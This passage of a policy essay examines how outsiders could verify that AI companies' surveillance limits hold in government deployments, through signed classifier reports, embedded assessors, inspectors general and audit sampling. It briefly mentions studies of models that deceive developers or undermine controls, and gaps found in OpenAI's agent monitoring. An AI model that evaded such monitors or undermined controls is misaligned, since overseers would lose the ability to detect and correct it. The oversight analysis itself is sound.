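A signed report from a government-run data center would therefore do little to rule out deliberate cheating by the agency. It would be more useful for detecting carelessness, which may be the more common problem. A contractor might switch off a filter while fixing a fault and forget to turn it back on, or a manager might quietly loosen a setting to stop complaints. Either change would show up in the hash. Deliberate tampering would need skilled people who knew its purpose, and any of them could later become a whistleblower.

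A cloud-only deployment, which OpenAI says it has with the Pentagon, changes whom outsiders have to trust. If OpenAI or its cloud supplier holds the machines, the customer cannot easily tamper with them, and outsiders would mainly use the signed reports to check OpenAI's claim that its classifiers are running. But OpenAI would then physically control the evidence about itself. Apple's arrangement with Google suggests a remedy in which one company writes the software, another holds the machines, and two chipmakers supply the signatures, so that no single company could fake a report. The government would still have some influence over all of them through their employees' security clearances.

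The report must also leave the classified network. Anthropic's static model on such a network could not send it out by itself, so an official would have to approve each file for release. The official could delay or withhold a file but could not change its totals without invalidating the signature, and the public could tell from a gap in the serial numbers that a report was missing.

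## Outside assessors at AI companies and official auditors in government

A signed counter can show that a surveillance classifier ran all month, but someone has to read the requests to judge whether an analyst broke a limit. By late 2026, two groups had some of the access needed to do that. Outside assessors were starting work inside Anthropic and OpenAI to study the models, their training and the companies' internal monitoring. Their published assignments don't cover government customers. Inspectors general, legislators and other officials can examine how an agency uses a model it has bought, but they usually check whether the agency followed the law, not the AI company's published limits.

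### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators permanent "employee-like access". Part of their job would be to verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in full in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). A ban on mass surveillance is arguably such a commitment.

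The arrangement Anthropic announced a month later has a narrower purpose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators will publish evidence and conclusions about "the risks involved in building our models". The first team comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a passage falls into one.

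In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and which conclusions this affected.

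Even so, METR's access let it catch a misleading public statement. In August, Anthropic had said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the best estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor could compare a company's public statement about surveillance with its signed contracts in the same way.

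METR's published reviews cover automated research and misaligned models, not what government customers do with Claude. Even if Anthropic had asked METR to review government use as well, METR could not have determined how the Pentagon used Claude, because Anthropic had no visibility into that deployment. METR could have reported that lack of visibility.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), which excludes all customer deployments, including the Pentagon's.

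Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, a company that analyzes the inner workings of models, is helping monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults.

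Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce gets six weeks of access to a handful of models, beginning in early December. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work, and each team member needs its approval. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can publish a list of the access it requested and the access OpenAI refused. The terms do not mention government customers or classified deployments.

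Apollo's interview rules would seriously hinder a check on government use. Apollo cannot publish an employee's statement unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the fact another way. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who had noticed a disabled classifier would be unlikely to report it to Apollo if her employer had to be involved. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

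Assessors have already run a test similar to the one needed to verify enforcement. In 2026 METR spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's October report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when the tests began. OpenAI has since begun monitoring those runs for its most capable models. The same kind of test on a government deployment, with mock surveillance requests in place of misbehaving agents, would show whether the promised classifier was running and what it caught. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments as one factor that determines risk, and a classified network is the deployment a company is most likely to leave out.

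### The auditors promised to the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is the broadest and vaguest of the three arrangements. On December 3 the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description that calls the accord nonbinding.

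Reuters does not mention any audit of government or classified use, or say what the auditors may publish, what the companies may redact or how independent an auditor must be. The one control it describes is meant to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". That control addresses a model that acts against its user's instructions, whereas the analyst's model would be doing what she asked.

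The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force that oversees the accord, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). This is awkward because the director coordinates the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, two of the customers that outsiders would most want an auditor to examine.

| Assessor | Scope | Right to publish | Redaction | Independence |
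|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks of building models | Yes, with no veto | Anthropic decides what fits preset categories | Donations fund METR; AI companies give it free access to models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine controls | Two reports | Confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavorable | OpenAI must approve employees for interviews |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | Yes | Confidential material | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
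| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Yes, on released models only | Non-public information | No fee; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Yes | Confidential material | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Accord auditors | "Model safety" | Not announced | Not announced | Each company hires its own |

### Officials who can see the use

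An inspector general works inside a department but reports to Congress as well as to the department's head, and has a legal right to its records. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general examined purchases similar to the analyst's file and found that three agencies, including ICE and Customs and Border Protection, had bought and used phone location data without completing the privacy assessments that federal law requires. The inspector general also found that a customs employee had used the data to track coworkers, which no technical proof or company policy could have revealed.

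The inspector general judged the purchases against federal law and the department's own policies. Most would have passed if the agencies had completed their paperwork, even if the vendor had publicly promised that nobody would use its software that way. A Pentagon inspector general would probably also disregard a limit that an AI company had stated only in a blog post. A limit in the signed contract is better suited to an audit, because inspectors general regularly audit contracts. They normally check whether the supplier delivered what the government paid for, but nothing prevents them from checking whether the department met its own obligations.

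The Defense Secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing matters that involve intelligence or operational plans if he decides national security requires it. Congress must then be notified. The President can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump has done.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress and publishes most of its reports. It has less access to intelligence agencies, which have long resisted its reviews of their operations. But its work elsewhere shows how little agencies can know about their own use of a technology. In 2021 the GAO asked federal agencies about their use of face recognition systems owned by others, such as state police or private companies. Of 14 agencies whose employees used such systems, 13 did not keep track of which ones. One agency told the auditors that its employees used none, then polled its employees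 and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

Congressional intelligence committees can demand briefings on classified programs and cut the programs' budgets. Both chambers have procedures for publishing classified information over the President's objection, but members rarely try to use them. A committee can ask whatever it likes, so it could check whether an agency was complying with a company's published limit, provided it knew that both the limit and the deployment existed.

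The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on privacy. It can read classified records and interview officials, and it has published detailed accounts of secret surveillance, but it cannot order an agency to change anything. By law, it has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the three Democrats, which left one member, Beth Williams, whose term was due to end a year later. Without a quorum, the board cannot begin new investigations.

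Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has more power than any of these American bodies. Judges in his office must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect, and his inspectors visit the intelligence agencies and read samples of their records. British intelligence agencies generally need a warrant to keep a bulk dataset about people who are mostly of no interest to them, so his office could review a British analyst's file of phone locations twice, when her agency sought the warrant and when inspectors sampled her searches. He would assess whether the searches were lawful, necessary and proportionate, but he would not check them against an AI provider's usage policy unless Parliament or a contract required it.

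Inspection also depends on what the inspectors get to see. In 2019 the commissioner concluded that MI5, the domestic security service, had handled intercepted data in an "undoubtedly unlawful" way. His inspectors learned of the problem only when MI5 told them. A tribunal later found that the failings went back to 2014. The public learned the details through a lawsuit by the civil liberties group Liberty.

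### Public lists of AI use and the FBI's Rekognition entry

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. A 2020 executive order introduced the requirement, and Congress later made it law. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies. They are the easiest official record for an outsider to check, because nobody needs a clearance or a lawsuit to read them.

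The inventories are also incomplete. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish theirs, and other agencies can leave out AI in national security systems, so the analyst's work would not appear in any published inventory. The GAO reviewed an early round in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported any uses.

One entry in the Justice Department's inventory did let reporters test a company's stated limit. In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition technology, and in 2021 extended it indefinitely. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop noticed that the inventory listed an FBI project based on Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. The FBI was starting to customize the service to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images it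 had lawfully acquired.

Amazon replied that the moratorium covers only Rekognition's face comparison feature, and only its use by police departments in criminal investigations. It called the suggestion that it had relaxed the moratorium "false" and said that nothing in the entry indicated a violation. That is plausible, since Rekognition can find a gun in a photograph without comparing faces. But "identifying information" could easily include faces, and the entry did not list which features the FBI had turned on. Amazon's reply also showed that the limit was narrower than many had assumed, and its wording leaves room to argue that the FBI is not a "police department."

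Amazon could have settled the question with its billing records. A government inventory could also settle it if agencies had to list the features they use and any vendor limits on those features. The Justice Department would have needed to add only one line to its inventory.

### What a random sample can find

Neither an inspector general nor an outside assessor could read every request an agency makes, so they would have to take a sample. If a share *p* of sessions break a limit, the chance that a random sample of *n* sessions contains no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which rises toward 1 as the sample grows.

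If one session in 1,000 breaks the limit, a sample of 1,000 sessions has a 63% chance of including a violation, because the chance that all 1,000 comply is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With 3,000 sessions, the chance of including a violation rises to 95%. A sample of 3,000 works about as well for an agency with 100,000 sessions a year as for one with 100 million.

| Share of sessions that break the limit | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 3,000 | Sample of 10,000 |
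|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

At 12 minutes a session, the pace SWIFT's overseers could have kept at the Treasury, one person would need 15 weeks to review 3,000 sessions. If the review found no violations, the auditor could state with 95% confidence that fewer than one session in 1,000 broke the limit. In an agency with a million sessions a year, there could still be almost 1,000 violations.

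These figures assume that the log is complete, the auditor chooses sessions at random and the reviewer recognizes every violation she reads. The last assumption is optimistic. If she recognizes only 60% of violations, her chance of finding one among 3,000 sessions falls from 95% to 83%, and she would need to read about 5,000 sessions to restore it to 95%. She would do far worse against an analyst who had split one forbidden search into hundreds of innocent-looking requests. She would have a better chance of catching him if the auditor drew whole working days at random and she read everything a user asked on each day.

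An incomplete log is worse, because a larger sample can't fix it. If the agency runs a second copy of the model without logging it, the auditor can't sample any of that copy's sessions. The omission may be unintentional, as the employees' 1,000 forgotten face searches suggest. The auditor should therefore spend some of her time looking for missing deployments, for example by comparing the agency's list of systems with the provider's invoices.

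An auditor can also sample where violations are likely. Suppose 20,000 of the million sessions opened a purchased dataset, and all 1,000 violations are among them. One in 20 of those sessions breaks the limit, so a random sample of 60 would include at least one violation with 95% probability. The auditor could review a few hundred of these sessions closely and spread the rest of her sample across the whole log, in case she guessed wrong about where to look.

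### A yes-or-no finding

A cleared auditor who finds something then has to tell people who are not cleared. She could do so without describing any operation if everyone had settled the possible answers beforehand:

1. Before signing the contract, the provider and the agency write a short list of questions based on the published limits. Classification officials approve every possible answer in advance.
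2. The agency gives the auditor a signed list of its deployments, which she compares with the provider's records.
3. She draws the sample herself and reads it in a secure room, with the power to ask users for an explanation.
4. Once a year she publishes the answers. Officials can delay publication for a fixed period but cannot edit it.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the signed contract contain the published limit, word for word? | Yes / No |
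| Did the provider's classifier run on every listed deployment? | Yes / No / Could not determine |
| Did the sample include a use that broke the limit? | Yes / No / Could not determine |
| Did anyone restrict the auditor's access? | Yes / No |

A foreign spy who saw a "yes" to the third question would learn that someone in a large department misused a model sometime in the past year, but not the office, the target or the method. The government might still object that any confirmed fact can help an adversary, but the Treasury's exact counts of blocked searches revealed more.

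Auditors need to be able to answer "could not determine", because otherwise one who had seen half the logs would have to choose between two misleading answers. The Pentagon's financial auditors already give this kind of answer. They examine the department's accounts every year, including those of secret programs, and each year from 2018 to 2025 they reported that they could not obtain enough evidence to give an opinion. Those reports embarrassed the department without exposing any secret program. But since 2018, federal accounting rules have let agencies alter their public financial statements to protect classified activities, sometimes without telling readers, so auditors' answers about AI use need protection from similar editing.

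The fourth question comes from the assessors' work at the AI companies. METR, Apollo and Transluce all negotiated the right to say when a company's restrictions had affected their conclusions. This right places little burden on the company, and it keeps readers from mistaking a redacted report for a complete one.

### Capture, narrow questions and secret evidence

Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for financial auditors, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR partly answers this by having a conflict-of-interest policy and relying on donations, though AI companies also give it free access to their models.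 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would probably have left out.

Funding creates a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially, yet it pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, and the company has promised a proposal on government support by December 15. Government money would make an evaluator less dependent on the company but would be a poor choice for auditing the government's own use, because the evaluator would then rely on the customer for its income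 as well as its clearances. A fund that Congress controlled would be safer.

An honest audit can still mislead readers if its scope is narrow. Someone who hears that outside experts work inside OpenAI may assume they check all of OpenAI's promises, including its red lines for the Pentagon. The researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and no access to the company's internal messages, which might reveal problems nobody thought to ask about. A yes-or-no report has the same weakness because it covers only the questions on its list. An agency that agreed to questions about surveillance of Americans could truthfully pass while using the model for something the public had never considered.

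Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a deeper objection to relying on experts who cannot show their evidence. She argues that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, so an auditor's verdict rests on private judgment that others cannot examine or learn from. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled measure. A ban on tracking Americans without a court order is much easier to test, but if the contract bans only "intentional" tracking, compliance becomes as hard to verify as the claims she criticizes.

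Because of the secrecy, the public would still have to trust one person's word. A second reader with the same clearance could reduce that risk. Transluce sends its unredacted report to a committee of OpenAI's board, but the full version of a government audit should go to people who work for neither the provider nor the agency, such as staff of the congressional intelligence committees. They could reread a random 300 of the auditor's 3,000 sessions. If she had ignored 20 violations, they would have an 88% chance of coming across at least one.
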